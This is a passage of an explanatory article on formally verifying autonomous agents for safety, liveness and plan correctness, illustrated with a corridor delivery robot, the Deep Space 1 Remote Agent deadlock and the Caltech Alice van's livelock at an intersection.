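# Agents that must satisfy safety invariants, liveness and plan correctness at once: how the three verification goals interact

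## What safety, liveness and plan correctness each demand

Formal verification uses mathematics and logic to show that a system meets its specification, a precise written statement of what it must and must not do. An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own actions, such as a delivery robot, a spacecraft controller, or a program built on a language model that sends emails and edits files for someone. Engineers who verify such agents usually want safety, liveness and plan correctness. Safety means that the agent never enters a forbidden state, such as a collision or a flat battery. Liveness means that it keeps making progress towards its goal. Plan correctness means that each step of its plan is permitted and possible when the agent takes it, and that carrying out the plan reaches the goal.

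Safety, liveness and plan correctness are each easy to satisfy if the other two don't matter. For example, a delivery robot that never leaves its charger will never run out of battery, but it will never deliver anything. Meeting all three at once is harder. A new safety rule can block the only route to the goal, and a plan that satisfies every rule in the planner's model can still fail because the real floor differs from that model.

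Computer scientists defined safety and liveness in the 1970s and 1980s for programs in which several processes run at the same time, and the definitions apply to today's agents with little change.

### States, traces, "always" and "eventually"

A state is a description of the agent and its surroundings at one moment. A trace is the sequence of states and actions that one run of the agent produces. Many agents run indefinitely, so the theory treats every trace as infinite. If a run stops, its last state repeats forever. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) define a property as a set of acceptable traces. An agent has the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set.

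The example from here on is a robot in a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. The charger and a stack of parcels are in cell 0, and customers collect parcels in cell 5. The robot carries one parcel at a time and must keep delivering forever. In one step it can move to a neighbouring cell, which uses one unit of charge, or wait, which uses none. In cell 0 it can also use a step to fill its battery. A state consists of the robot's cell, its charge and whether it is carrying a parcel. The table shows the robot's charge in each cell on a direct trip to cell 5 and back, for two battery sizes.

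| Cell (also the distance to the charger) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity 8, way out | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Capacity 8, way back | – | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Capacity 11, way out | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Capacity 11, way back | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Real applications have requirements much like the two in the toy corridor example. *Timed Multiset Rewriting and the Verification of Time-Sensitive Distributed Systems* mentions that drones delivering packages should not run out of energy or fall into endless activity that achieves nothing.

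Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, supplies the notation. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1993), in *Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs*, gives the definitions. "Always F", written □F, is true of a trace s₀, s₁, s₂, … if F is true of every tail sₙ, sₙ₊₁, … of it. "Eventually F", written ◇F, means that "always not F" is false, so F is true now or at some later time. "F leads to G" means that whenever F becomes true, G is true then or later. The robot's two requirements are now short:

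- □(charge ≥ 1): the charge is always at least 1.
- □◇(delivery): however far the run has gone, another delivery lies ahead.

Temporal logic is still in use. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as the dominant specification language for verifying agents built on large language models. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) sets out 30 temporal-logic properties for such systems, grouped under liveness, safety, completeness and fairness.

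### Safety

The split between safety and liveness goes back to *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977). The best method of the day was Robert Floyd's, from 1967, which suited programs that take an input, compute and stop. A Floyd proof had two parts, showing that the program could not stop with a wrong answer and that it did stop. Lamport recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024) that few multiprocess programs should ever stop, so he had to generalise both parts. The first became safety, which means that some bad thing will not happen, and the second became liveness, which means that some good thing must happen.

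The simplest safety property is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state of every run. "The charge is at least 1" is an invariant. Other safety properties concern the order of events, for example "the robot never recharges twice without a delivery in between". The robot's cell, charge and load are not enough to tell whether it has broken this rule. But if the state also records whether a delivery has happened since the last recharge, the rule becomes an invariant over the larger state. Lamport points out that adding variables in this way can turn any safety property into an invariant.

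Alpern and Schneider call P a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. In symbols, if σ is not in P, then for some i, the first i states of σ followed by any infinite sequence β still give a trace outside P. Every violation therefore occurs at a definite point in the trace.

To prove an invariant, one checks that it holds at the start and that no step from a state where it holds can break it. The robot can easily maintain its invariant forever by rejecting any move that would leave its charge below 1.

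With a battery of capacity 8, the robot reaches cell 5 with 3 units left, delivers its parcel, turns back and reaches cell 3 with 1 unit. One more move would empty the battery, so the rule forbids it. The robot stays in cell 3 for ever, having delivered once without breaking the rule. The safety proof is sound, but it does not rule out getting stuck. Lamport's 1977 example has the same gap. One process puts messages into a buffer that can hold b of them, another takes them out, and the proof shows that the number in the buffer always stays between 0 and b. The proof holds even for runs in which only one of the two processes ever gets a turn.

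A system is in deadlock when no permitted step is possible or when each component is waiting for another. The robot in cell 3 is in deadlock because it can only wait. Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock as a safety property, even though deadlock is a loss of progress, because a deadlock begins at an identifiable moment and cannot be repaired afterwards. The definition of a safety violation requires only those two things.

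Rules on states are convenient for present-day agents because they apply whatever the agent's reasons for acting. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) calls the set of acceptable states the "safety envelope" and aims to guarantee that the agent stays inside it under any policy it may generate. The proof then has to cover only the small mechanism that guards the envelope, not the open-ended generator behind it. But the stranded robot never left its envelope, so this kind of guarantee has to be paired with another.

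### Liveness

A liveness property requires that something eventually happen. Alpern and Schneider define P as a liveness property if every finite trace α has an infinite continuation β such that α followed by β is in P. A robot that has sat on its charger for a million steps has not yet violated "always eventually a delivery", because it may set out on the next step. A finite part of a trace can reveal a violation of a safety property but never of a liveness property, as Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Sarac (2023) explain in *Quantitative safety and liveness*. For the same reason, a runtime monitor, which checks an agent's actions as they occur, can enforce only safety properties, a limit that *VIGIL* (2026) takes from Schneider.

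The definition sets no bounds on the continuation β, so β may require more charge than the robot has. Most of the conflict between safety and liveness comes from this lack of bounds.

Liveness proofs need a different technique, which is to find a quantity that cannot fall for ever, such as a whole number that never goes below zero, and show that it keeps falling until the good thing happens. For the robot on its way out, this quantity is the distance to cell 5, which counts down from 5 to 0. Such a proof also needs a fairness assumption, because otherwise the robot could wait for ever. Lamport distinguishes two strengths of fairness. Under weak fairness, a step that stays possible without interruption must eventually happen. Under strong fairness, a step must eventually happen if it keeps becoming possible, even if it also keeps becoming impossible.

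The countdown also relies on safety. The robot gets from cell 1 to cell 5 only if it has charge for each move, and having that charge is an invariant. In *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, Owicki and Lamport use invariants as premises in liveness proofs. So although safety and liveness can obstruct each other, a well-chosen invariant often makes a liveness proof possible.

A badly chosen safety invariant can prevent progress. Suppose an engineer finds the robot dead in cell 3 and tightens the rule so that the charge must always be greater than the distance to the charger. The robot can no longer be stranded, because each move towards the charger lowers both the charge and the distance by one, so the rule still holds after the move. But the battery holds only 8 units. The robot has 5 left in cell 3 and would have 4 in cell 4, which is not greater than the distance of 4.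 So it turns back at cell 3, recharges, and repeats the trip indefinitely. It delivers no parcels, although it delivered one under the looser rule. This is livelock, in which an agent keeps acting but gets no nearer its goal.

No third rule would help this robot. A round trip uses 10 units of charge and at least 1 must remain at the end, so the robot needs a battery that holds at least 11 units to keep delivering forever.

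### Every requirement splits in two

Most requirements people write down mix safety and liveness, as in "keep the charge at 1 or more, and deliver forever". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of traces is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, following Gordon Plotkin's observation that safety properties are the closed sets of traces and liveness properties are the dense sets.

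Every property P is the intersection of a safety property S and a liveness property L. Let S be the set of traces whose every finite prefix can be extended to a trace in P. S is a safety property because any trace outside it has a finite prefix that cannot be extended this way, so every continuation of that prefix is also outside S. Let L contain all traces that are in P or outside S. Every trace in P is also in S, so the traces in both S and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite prefix has a continuation in L. If the prefix can be extended to a trace in P, that trace is in L. If it cannot, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

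The theorem covers only properties that are true or false of a single trace. It does not cover "the robot succeeds in 99 runs out of 100", which depends on many runs. This restriction matters for agents whose choices are partly random. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* treats safety for these agents as probabilistic.

### Machine closure and dead ends

With a battery of capacity 11, the robot can do its job repeatedly. It arrives in cell 5 with 6 units, gets home with 1 and recharges. The loose rule, "charge at least 1", permits this, but it also permits moves that leave the robot stranded. Suppose that after delivering, the robot steps back to cell 4 with 5 units, then returns to cell 5 with 4. Home is five moves away, so if it heads there, it will reach cell 2 with 1 unit and be unable to move again without breaking the rule. It could no longer get home within the rule once it had re-entered cell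 5, three moves earlier. A state like that is a dead end, meaning that it breaks no rule itself, but the agent can no longer reach the goal from it without breaking one.

A specification free of dead ends is called machine closed. *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) defines the term for a safety property S paired with any other property L. The pair is machine closed if every finite trace that satisfies S can be extended to an infinite trace that satisfies both S and L. An agent that keeps to S is then in no danger of "painting itself into a corner", a phrase Lamport borrows.

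Lamport also explains that when a pair is not machine closed, the liveness property imposes an extra safety property. For the robot, "charge at least 1, and deliver for ever" also requires the charge to stay greater than the distance to the charger, which is the strict rule. To see why, call the charge minus the distance the margin. Waiting or moving towards the charger leaves the margin unchanged, moving away lowers it by 2, and only recharging raises it. A robot whose margin has fallen to zero or below can therefore never reach the charger with a unit to spare, while a robot with a margin of 1 or more always can. So the runs that can still be completed are exactly those in which the margin has never dropped below 1.

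With capacity 11, the strict rule and endless delivery form a machine-closed pair, because whatever the robot has done so far, it can still go home, recharge fully and make a full trip. With capacity 8, the same rule doesn't help, because no run is both safe and live, even if the robot starts fully charged on its charger.

Machine closure keeps delivery possible, but a robot under the strict rule may still sit on its charger for ever. Branching-time logics can state this possibility directly, as "on every path, at every point, some path leads to a delivery". Guaranteeing that a delivery happens requires a fairness assumption or a controller that picks the right moves.

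A blog post, *Machine Closure* (2020), illustrates how rules can leave dead ends. An agent starts at the bottom left of a grid and has to reach the top right corner. It must keep out of one forbidden region, and it may only move up or to the right. Some legal paths lead into a pocket beside the forbidden region, where the agent gets stuck because it cannot move left or down. An agent that sees only its neighbouring squares cannot tell that it is walking into the pocket, so it would need foresight to avoid it. The strict battery rule works because it supplies that foresight in advance, as a distance to the charger that the robot can look up at each step.

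The post adds that a specification need not be machine closed if it only describes what people want, but it should be if it governs the agent's actual steps. "Charge at least 1, and deliver for ever" is a reasonable requirement for a robot but a poor rule for choosing its steps. A few lines of arithmetic give a better rule in the corridor, but larger systems need a synthesis algorithm to find one.

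### Deadlines

"Deliver for ever" is a liveness property that sets no limit on the wait between parcels. Adding a deadline, such as "never more than 12 steps between deliveries", turns it into a safety property. If 12 steps pass without a delivery and the thirteenth brings none either, the robot has visibly failed, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the failure. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, attributes this change to the fact that time always moves on. Requiring something good to happen within a certain time, rather than just eventually, gives the requirement many of the characteristics of safety.

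A monitor can check a deadline, which is an advantage, but the deadline also creates new dead ends. After a delivery, the robot needs five steps to get home, one to recharge and five to come back, for a total of 11. If it wastes two steps anywhere on the way, it can no longer be on time, although it won't break any rule until the thirteenth step. The strict rule would have to account for time as well as battery charge.

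Abadi and Lamport represent time by an ordinary variable, *now*, and a deadline by the rule that *now* may not pass a certain value until the action has taken place. On paper, a system can satisfy this rule by keeping *now* from advancing. Their example is a queue that must send each message within a maximum delay but not before a minimum delay. If someone mistakenly sets the maximum below the minimum, time can never pass the deadline once a message reaches the head of the queue. Requiring time to go on forever does not help, because it only excludes every run in which a message arrives, and a deadline for outputs is not meant to forbid inputs. Abadi and Lamport call such specifications Zeno. Their test for avoiding them is again machine closure, this time between the timing rules and the requirement that time increase without bound.

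### Plan correctness

By Alpern and Schneider's theorem, plan correctness must be a combination of safety and liveness rather than a third kind of property. Their paper divides the total correctness of a program into a safety property, that the program never stops with a wrong answer, and a liveness property, that it stops. A plan divides the same way. Respecting preconditions is safety, because if the agent takes a step whose preconditions do not hold, the violation happens at a definite point and no later step can undo it. Reaching the goal is liveness, or safety if the plan has a deadline.

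Plan correctness is judged against a model, whereas safety and liveness, as defined so far, concern the traces the agent actually produces. A planner has no access to those traces, so it relies on a model that states what each action uses and changes. A plan is correct if it works in that model. Take the plan "load a parcel, charge, go out five cells, deliver, come back five cells". The plan is correct in a model where each move uses 1 unit of charge and the battery holds 11. If the battery holds 8, the plan is incorrect, and a checker can identify that the eighth move would leave a charge of 0.

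Suppose someone lays a strip of carpet between cells 2 and 3 without telling the planner, and each crossing now uses 2 units of charge. The robot sets out with 11 units, has 9 in cell 2, 7 in cell 3 and 5 when it delivers. On the way back it has 3 in cell 3 and 1 in cell 2, then runs out in cell 1, one move short of the charger, so a plan that was correct in the planner's model fails in the actual corridor.

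Whether the strict rule would have saved the robot depends on how much of the corridor is carpeted. With the single strip, a robot that reads its battery gauge before each move reaches cell 4 with 6 units. It calculates that it would have 5 in cell 5, and because the rule requires more than 5, it goes home. It arrives with 1 unit and the parcel still on board, so it stays safe but makes no deliveries. If carpet covers the whole corridor, the rule no longer keeps the robot safe. The robot reaches cell 3 with 5 units, turns back, has 3 in cell 2, and calculates that it will have 2 in cell 1. It actually has 1 there, and the last move needs 2, so it can't get home. The proof that the robot can always get home assumed that each move uses one unit. Verifiers call this an environment assumption, and every guarantee about a physical agent contains some.

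### What the agent believes

One response is to verify only the agent's decisions and leave the world out of the proof. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) develops this approach for "belief, desire, intention" agents. A belief in these programs is an entry in a store of facts, such as "the human is in this square", which the program updates from its sensors and consults before it acts. Goals and intentions are similar entries, so a tool can inspect them all.

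Dennis and colleagues verify what the agent believes rather than what is true in the world. Instead of □¬bad (nothing bad ever happens), they check □B¬bad (the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening), where B stands for "the agent believes that". Liveness changes in the same way, from ◇good to ◇B good. They use a model checker, a program that explores every possible execution. Whenever the agent consults its sensors, the checker tries every combination of readings, so the result holds for any incoming information and doesn't require a model of the world.

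In their simplest case, a robot searches collapsed buildings for survivors, with the search area reduced to a three-by-three grid. The model checker proved that if the robot believes it can leave the area, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. It also proved that if the robot never believes it sees the human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. Neither result establishes that the robot actually finds anyone. To prove that it does, Dennis and colleagues had to add three assumptions: the sensors report a human exactly when one is in the robot's square, the robot is where it believes it is, and the human stays put. If the human can move, the proof fails because the robot and human might never be in the same square at the same time.

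Liveness is weakened more than safety in this exchange, because progress usually depends on conditions outside the agent's control. A second robot in the same study lifts rubble until its sensors indicate that the human is clear. Nobody can prove that it will ever believe the human to be free, as the rubble may never end. Dennis and colleagues could prove that once the robot believes it knows where the human is, it will eventually either intend to free them or believe them free. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, report a similarly limited guarantee for a satellite that has to stay on a set path. No proof can show that it never drifts off, but they could verify that if it notices it has left the path, it will form an intention to return. They also tried to prove that the satellite would always get back to its path eventually. The attempt failed, but it led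 them to several bugs. In one, a request to move elsewhere that arrived at the wrong moment made the satellite try to reach two places at once.

Fisher and colleagues defend the approach on two grounds. First, a perfect model of the world is out of reach, so a proof about real effects can never fully guarantee them. Second, the approach separates an agent that knowingly chooses a dangerous action from one that causes danger because its information was wrong, much as people do when they judge each other. The method is still in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives as a typical property that the agent will eventually believe it has reached the goal location, and recommends checking this on the same code that will run in operation.

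The corridor example shows the drawback of verifying only what an agent believes. Suppose the robot has no gauge and works out its charge by counting moves. When it runs flat in cell 1, it has made nine moves and believes it has 2 units left, which is more than the distance to the charger. According to its beliefs, it has obeyed the strict rule throughout, so a proof that it always believes itself safe would be valid. Such a proof becomes easier the less the agent measures, since an agent that never looks at a gauge never comes to believe that its battery is low. Fisher and colleagues accept that their method covers only part of the verification, and that someone else has to establish, by testing or by other mathematics, how accurate the agent's beliefs are.

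The method also requires that a tool can read the agent's beliefs. Fisher and colleagues chose agents with explicit beliefs and goals partly because it is often unclear why a system controlled by a neural network acts as it does. The same concern applies to language models, which are neural networks.

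## NASA's Remote Agent: a deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent was a program that planned and carried out a spacecraft's activities. NASA ran it in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous October to test 12 new technologies. Ground teams usually control a spacecraft with long lists of timed commands, but the Remote Agent accepted goals, such as "thrust for at most 12 hours", and worked out the commands itself.

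Less than 24 hours into the experiment, Remote Agent stopped carrying out its plan and left the ion engine running. Two parts of the program were each waiting for a signal from the other, though the plan was sound and the spacecraft was working normally. Two years earlier, NASA researchers had used a model checker to find the same mistake in a different part of the program.

### The planner, the executive and the diagnosis component

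*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the Remote Agent's three main components in detail. One of them, the planner, turned goals into a schedule of tasks, using a model of the spacecraft that specified what each activity needs and what it rules out. For example, thrusting uses 2,416 watts, needs the spacecraft to point in a constant direction, and must have a standby period immediately before and after it. The planner searched for a schedule that obeyed all these rules, and each search took 50 to 90 minutes.

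The executive carried out the plan by breaking each task into smaller steps and finally into commands. It ran many tasks at once in separate threads, which are sequences of instructions within a program that take turns on the processor. The diagnosis component, Livingstone, compared the commands with the sensor readings, inferred which state each device was in, and suggested repairs. If the repairs failed, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft in a safe standby state and requested a new plan from the planner.

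Tasks in the executive often needed some condition to hold while they ran, such as "the camera is on". Two tasks could need opposite conditions, so each task first had to lock its condition in a shared lock table. The task then made the condition true, and the table recorded it as achieved. A separate database listed every condition that currently held on board. If the table showed a condition as locked and achieved but the database no longer listed it, the condition was broken, perhaps because a switch had failed.

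A background process called a daemon looked for these mismatches. It slept until the table or the database changed, then woke up and compared the two. If it found a broken condition, the executive had to interrupt the tasks that relied on that condition and try to restore it.

The lock table was meant to maintain the invariant that every locked and achieved condition is true. No program can guarantee this invariant at every moment, because hardware can fail at any time. The executive could only guarantee that whenever a locked condition broke, it would eventually notify the tasks that depended on it. That is a liveness property, and it holds only if the daemon wakes up when it should.

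### The 1997 check with SPIN

In April and May 1997, while the Remote Agent was still in development, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center analysed part of its executive with the SPIN model checker. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe this work and a second analysis, done after the flight, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

SPIN works on a model of a program, and the model is written in a language called PROMELA. Each state of the model records the value of every variable and the point that each process has reached. SPIN starts from the initial state, follows every step that any process could take next, and repeats this from each new state until it has covered every behaviour of the model. A test run covers only one order of steps, and the tester usually can't control which one.

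To check a liveness property, SPIN builds an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite runs that violate the property. It then searches for a run of the model that the automaton accepts. Because the model has finitely many states, if such a run exists, there is one that follows a path into a loop and repeats the loop forever. SPIN prints this run as an error trace, which an engineer can replay step by step.

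Havelund and colleagues reduced about 3,000 lines of the executive's LISP code to a 500-line model that kept the operations on the lock table and left out most other details. They included only a few tasks and conditions to keep the number of states manageable. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one week. Individual searches typically covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds.

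The team checked two properties and found five errors.

| Property | Kind | How the team stated it | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release: a task releases all its locks before it ends | Safety | A check at the end of each task | 1 |
| Abort: if a locked condition breaks, every task that relies on it is eventually stopped | Liveness | □(condition broken → ◇tasks informed) | 3 |
| Neither | – | – | 1 (some code ran twice, which only wasted time) |

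The Remote Agent's programmers said they probably would not have found these errors otherwise. All four serious errors arose because processes interleaved in an order nobody had expected.

The release error shows how an action that serves liveness can break a safety rule. When a condition broke, the daemon interrupted the tasks that relied on it, as the abort property required. The programmers had made interrupted tasks release their locks before ending, but they had not protected the release code itself from interrupts. If the interrupt arrived while a task was releasing a lock, the task ended and the lock stayed in the table.

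### The missed signal, step by step

One of the three errors that violated the abort property was in the daemon. The programmers knew that a change might occur while the daemon was comparing the table with the database and could not receive a signal, so they gave each type of event a counter that went up with every signal. Before going to sleep, the daemon compared the current total with the last one it had recorded. If they differed, something had happened in the meantime, and the daemon checked again.

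SPIN found a run in which this precaution fails. The counts in the table below are only illustrative.

| Step | What happens | Signals so far | Daemon's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The daemon compares the lock table with the database and finds no mismatch. | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | The daemon compares the two counts. They are equal, so its next instruction is to wait. | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Another process runs before the daemon can carry out that instruction. A locked condition breaks and a signal goes out, but the daemon is not yet waiting for it. | 5 | 4 |
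| 4 | The daemon runs again, carries out the instruction to wait, and goes to sleep. | 5 | 4 |

A condition is now broken, the daemon is asleep, and the tasks that depend on the condition continue as if it still held. The counter has recorded an event, but the daemon has already made its comparison and won't check the counter again until another signal wakes it.

If the table or the database changes again, the daemon will wake up, compare them and find the mismatch. So the abort property fails only if no further signal ever comes. An engineer watching a test might see only a slow response, but SPIN can report the error because it searches for infinite runs.

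Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the comparison and the wait inside a critical section, a stretch of code that other processes cannot interrupt. The signal would then arrive either before the comparison, which would detect it, or after the daemon had gone to sleep, when it would wake the daemon. The rule that no other process may run between the comparison and the wait is another safety invariant that makes a liveness proof possible.

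### The deadlock in flight

The flight experiment began on 17 May 1999 at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time. The Remote Agent generated a plan, photographed asteroids for navigation and started the engine. When the team simulated a camera switch that was stuck on, the agent made a new plan that left the camera running. At about 7 a.m. the next day, the team noticed that the agent had not sent the expected command to stop the engine. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, estimate that the experiment had by then achieved 70% of its objectives.

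The team could tell from the telemetry that the Remote Agent was still running, that it had not abandoned the plan, and that the problem was more than one lost command. The executive still accepted low-level commands, so the team used them to collect more information before ending the run. Ron Garret recalls in *Lisping at JPL* (2002) that a live LISP prompt on the spacecraft, where engineers could type instructions to the running program, was invaluable in tracking down the problem. By late Tuesday afternoon, the team had found that the code that carried out plans was missing a critical section.

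Two threads in that code took turns. The first waited for an event, did its work and then signalled the second. The second waited for that signal and then produced the event that the first needed. Like the daemon, the first thread checked a counter before going to sleep, and again nothing prevented a signal from arriving between the check and the wait. In flight, a signal arrived in that gap, so the first thread missed it and went to sleep while the second waited for a signal that only the first could send.

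The missed signal did more harm here than it would have done to the daemon, which any later change to the table or the database could have woken. Each of these threads received signals only from the other, so one missed signal caused a deadlock that stopped both permanently.

Ground testing had never produced the fault. Havelund and colleagues report more than 300 hours of system-level testing. According to the NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory news release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth. But testers did not control the order in which the threads ran, which depended partly on the operating system and on whatever else the processor was doing. Repeated runs on the ground could therefore keep missing an order that occurred in space.

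### Why a correct plan did not help

The spacecraft team worried more about the planner than about the other two components, because on-board planning was furthest from the way they usually worked. The Remote Agent team ran 269 planner tests on each of six software releases, varying the starting state, the goals and parameters such as how long the spacecraft took to turn. The test generator made sure that every pair of parameter values occurred together in at least one test.

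This method found many bugs, but it could miss problems that depended on three values at once. One such problem arose from a particular combination of the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation session and the length of a turn. The tests also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. In early 1999 the project shortened the main scenario from six days to two, which removed the spare time between activities and made planning harder.

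In most of the problems found after these changes, the planner obeyed its rules but could not find a plan within the time limit. This is a failure of progress rather than plan correctness, and it matters because the spacecraft sits idle in standby while it waits for a new plan.

The planner might have to start again at any of 172,800 moments in the two-day scenario, too many for the team to test. They identified 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. The tests revealed two more bugs and indicated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible start times, or roughly 14 minutes of the two days. The team accepted this risk and prepared a procedure for continuing the experiment if the planner failed.

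In flight, the planner's search took a different path from the one in rehearsals, which alarmed the team for a while. The planner was solving a slightly different problem because the spacecraft's file of asteroid targets differed from the one on the ground, but it still produced a correct plan.

That plan included the end of thrusting, but the planner's model covered the spacecraft's devices and activities, not the threads that would carry out the plan. The plan's correctness therefore depended on the assumption that the executive would keep running. Replanning did not help either, because the executive requested a new plan when the current one failed, and this one had stalled without failing.

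The deadlock also threatened safety. In the corridor example, a robot that stops moving uses no charge, so its battery cannot run flat. Deep Space 1, however, stopped issuing commands while its engine was on, and the engine needed a command to turn off. The project had limited thrusting to about 12 hours so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid that July. If nobody had intervened, the engine would eventually have exceeded that limit. In a system like this, the executive can satisfy the safety property "never thrust too long" only by continuing to act.

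The designers had provided a safeguard that did not depend on the executive. A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's separate fault-protection software, could shut down the whole Remote Agent. Using it protected the spacecraft but meant losing the rest of the two-day experiment.

### The patch and the second flight

The team quickly wrote a patch, but the Deep Space 1 project decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough and the fault seemed very unlikely to recur in a short run. The project had been making similar decisions for months. Any change to a tested program meant testing it again, and there was little time left on the most realistic test equipment. A review board had already rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including 6 of the last 10. It often preferred to keep a known bug and choose a scenario that would not trigger it.

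The team instead designed a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives, tested it overnight, and prepared a procedure in case the deadlock came back. They ran the scenario on Friday, 21 May, with the faulty code still in place. The deadlock did not recur, and the experiment met all its objectives.

A different fault appeared during this second run, when a message about the state of the engine was lost before it reached the Remote Agent. The program's record of the engine then no longer matched the real engine. Bernard and colleagues explain that repeating such messages regularly would have prevented this, but the team had considered that beyond the scope of an experiment. The mismatch was harmless. The daemon could not have detected it, because the daemon compared the lock table with the database and had no independent data on the engine.

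### Finding the error again after the flight

The Ames researchers wanted to know whether their tools could have found the fault. They received the executive's source code on the Friday of the second run and gave themselves the weekend. They knew only that the fault involved messages exchanged between a planner process and an executive process, and they had no contact with the people who had debugged the program.

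One group read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. A second group received these lines without being told where the suspected error was. By Sunday morning they had written a small model in Java, which the tool Java PathFinder translated into PROMELA for SPIN to check. SPIN found the same deadlock that had occurred in flight.

The weekend showed that a model checker could confirm a suspicion quickly. It is weaker evidence that the same method would have found the error before the flight, because the researchers already knew that an error existed and roughly what it involved. Members of both groups also recognised the pattern from 1997, and people reading the code had cut it down to a size that SPIN could handle. Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier experience helped greatly, and describe the result as evidence that model checking is useful for focused questions.

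### What the 1997 check left uncovered

The programmers wrote the faulty code after the first analysis, so even a complete check of the executive in 1997 would have missed it. Havelund and colleagues add that they aimed to evaluate the technology and had neither the assignment nor the resources to verify the whole executive. The Remote Agent's formal qualification for flight relied on conventional testing.

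The check could also miss errors in the code it covered. The researchers simplified the LISP by hand and did not prove that their simplifications preserved every error. Each error they found in the model was also in the real program, but the real program may have had others that the model left out. A clean result from SPIN would have applied only to the model, with its few tasks and conditions.

The flight team's own tests had a different gap. Bernard and colleagues explain that the team chose tests to exercise the models of the spacecraft, and only incidentally tested the general-purpose programs that used those models. This was reasonable for old code that had already run with many models, but the plan-execution code was newer. They recommend formal verification for these general-purpose programs in particular. It is expensive, but many missions can reuse the programs and share the cost.

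## Caltech's driverless van Alice: an emergency brake that stopped progress

In 2007, Alice, a driverless van from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), got stuck in the middle of a busy intersection while every part of its control software was still running and issuing commands. This was livelock, whereas the Remote Agent got stuck because two threads were each waiting for the other.

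Alice was a converted Ford van. A team of about 50 students and researchers spent 15 months preparing it for the Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles organised by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). To reach the final, a vehicle had to pass three qualifying tests. Wongpiromsarn (2010), in *Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems*, describes the one Alice failed. Ten to twelve cars with human drivers circled the outside of a road shaped like a figure eight. Alice started on the single-lane road across the middle and had to stop at a T-junction, turn left into the traffic, and then keep circling one half of the figure for 30 minutes. It had two attempts. Both times it got stuck at the corner of a sharp turn, repeatedly starting and braking, and nearly caused a collision. Burdick, duToit and colleagues report in *Sensing, Navigation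 and Reasoning Technologies for the DARPA Urban Challenge* that the van completed the other two tests but failed to qualify because it merged poorly.

### The layers of the control software

Alice's control software had several layers, each of which gave instructions to the one below:

- The mission planner chose a route, which is a sequence of roads that passes all of DARPA's checkpoints.
- The traffic planner applied the traffic rules. For example, it determined whether the van could overtake and when it could enter an intersection.
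- The path planner produced a path, a series of waypoints that avoided obstacles and met the traffic planner's constraints.
- The controller calculated the steering and acceleration needed to follow the path, and passed these commands to the hardware.

The controller also included an emergency brake, which the team called reactive obstacle avoidance. It could override the acceleration command and stop the van quickly if the van was about to hit something or had strayed too far from its path. The second trigger was necessary because the path planner guaranteed only that the path itself was free of obstacles.

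Wongpiromsarn and Murray write in *Distributed Mission and Contingency Management for the DARPA Urban Challenge* that Alice was meant to keep going as long as it was safe. Each layer tried to solve its own problems and reported a failure to the layer above only when it ran out of options. If the path planner found no clear path, for example, the traffic planner could permit overtaking, then reversing, then driving closer to obstacles. If all of these failed, the mission planner looked for another route.

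The team had anticipated some loops. *Situational Reasoning for Road Driving in an Urban Environment* (Du Toit, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, 2008) describes one in which the van backs away from an obstacle, finds a path, drives forward, detects a collision ahead and backs away again. The team added exits from such loops to the traffic planner, including limits on how often it could retry near the same place.

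Safety and progress also conflicted in another qualifying test, which had no live traffic, but the team could fix that problem overnight. Concrete barriers stood less than a metre from each side of the van at the start, closer than its normal safety margin allowed. Alice took nine minutes to leave the start area, then spent more than ten minutes failing to park in a tight space. For the second attempt, the team cut the default margin to the smallest value and relied on the software to slow the van near obstacles. Alice finished in about 23 minutes. The merging test had no single margin that the team could loosen.

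### The loop at the intersection

To protect the steering system, Alice's software limited how fast the wheels could turn to the side when the van was moving slowly. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, trace the failure to the combination of this limit, the emergency brake and the path planner:

1. The van pulls away slowly on a path with a sharp left turn. The steering cannot turn fast enough, so the van leaves the path.
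2. The emergency brake detects the deviation and slows the van down. The controller reports a failure to the path planner.
3. The path planner produces a new path, with an even sharper turn, to try to complete the merge.
4. The van sets off again at low speed, where the steering limit still applies. It leaves the new path as well, and the brake comes on again.

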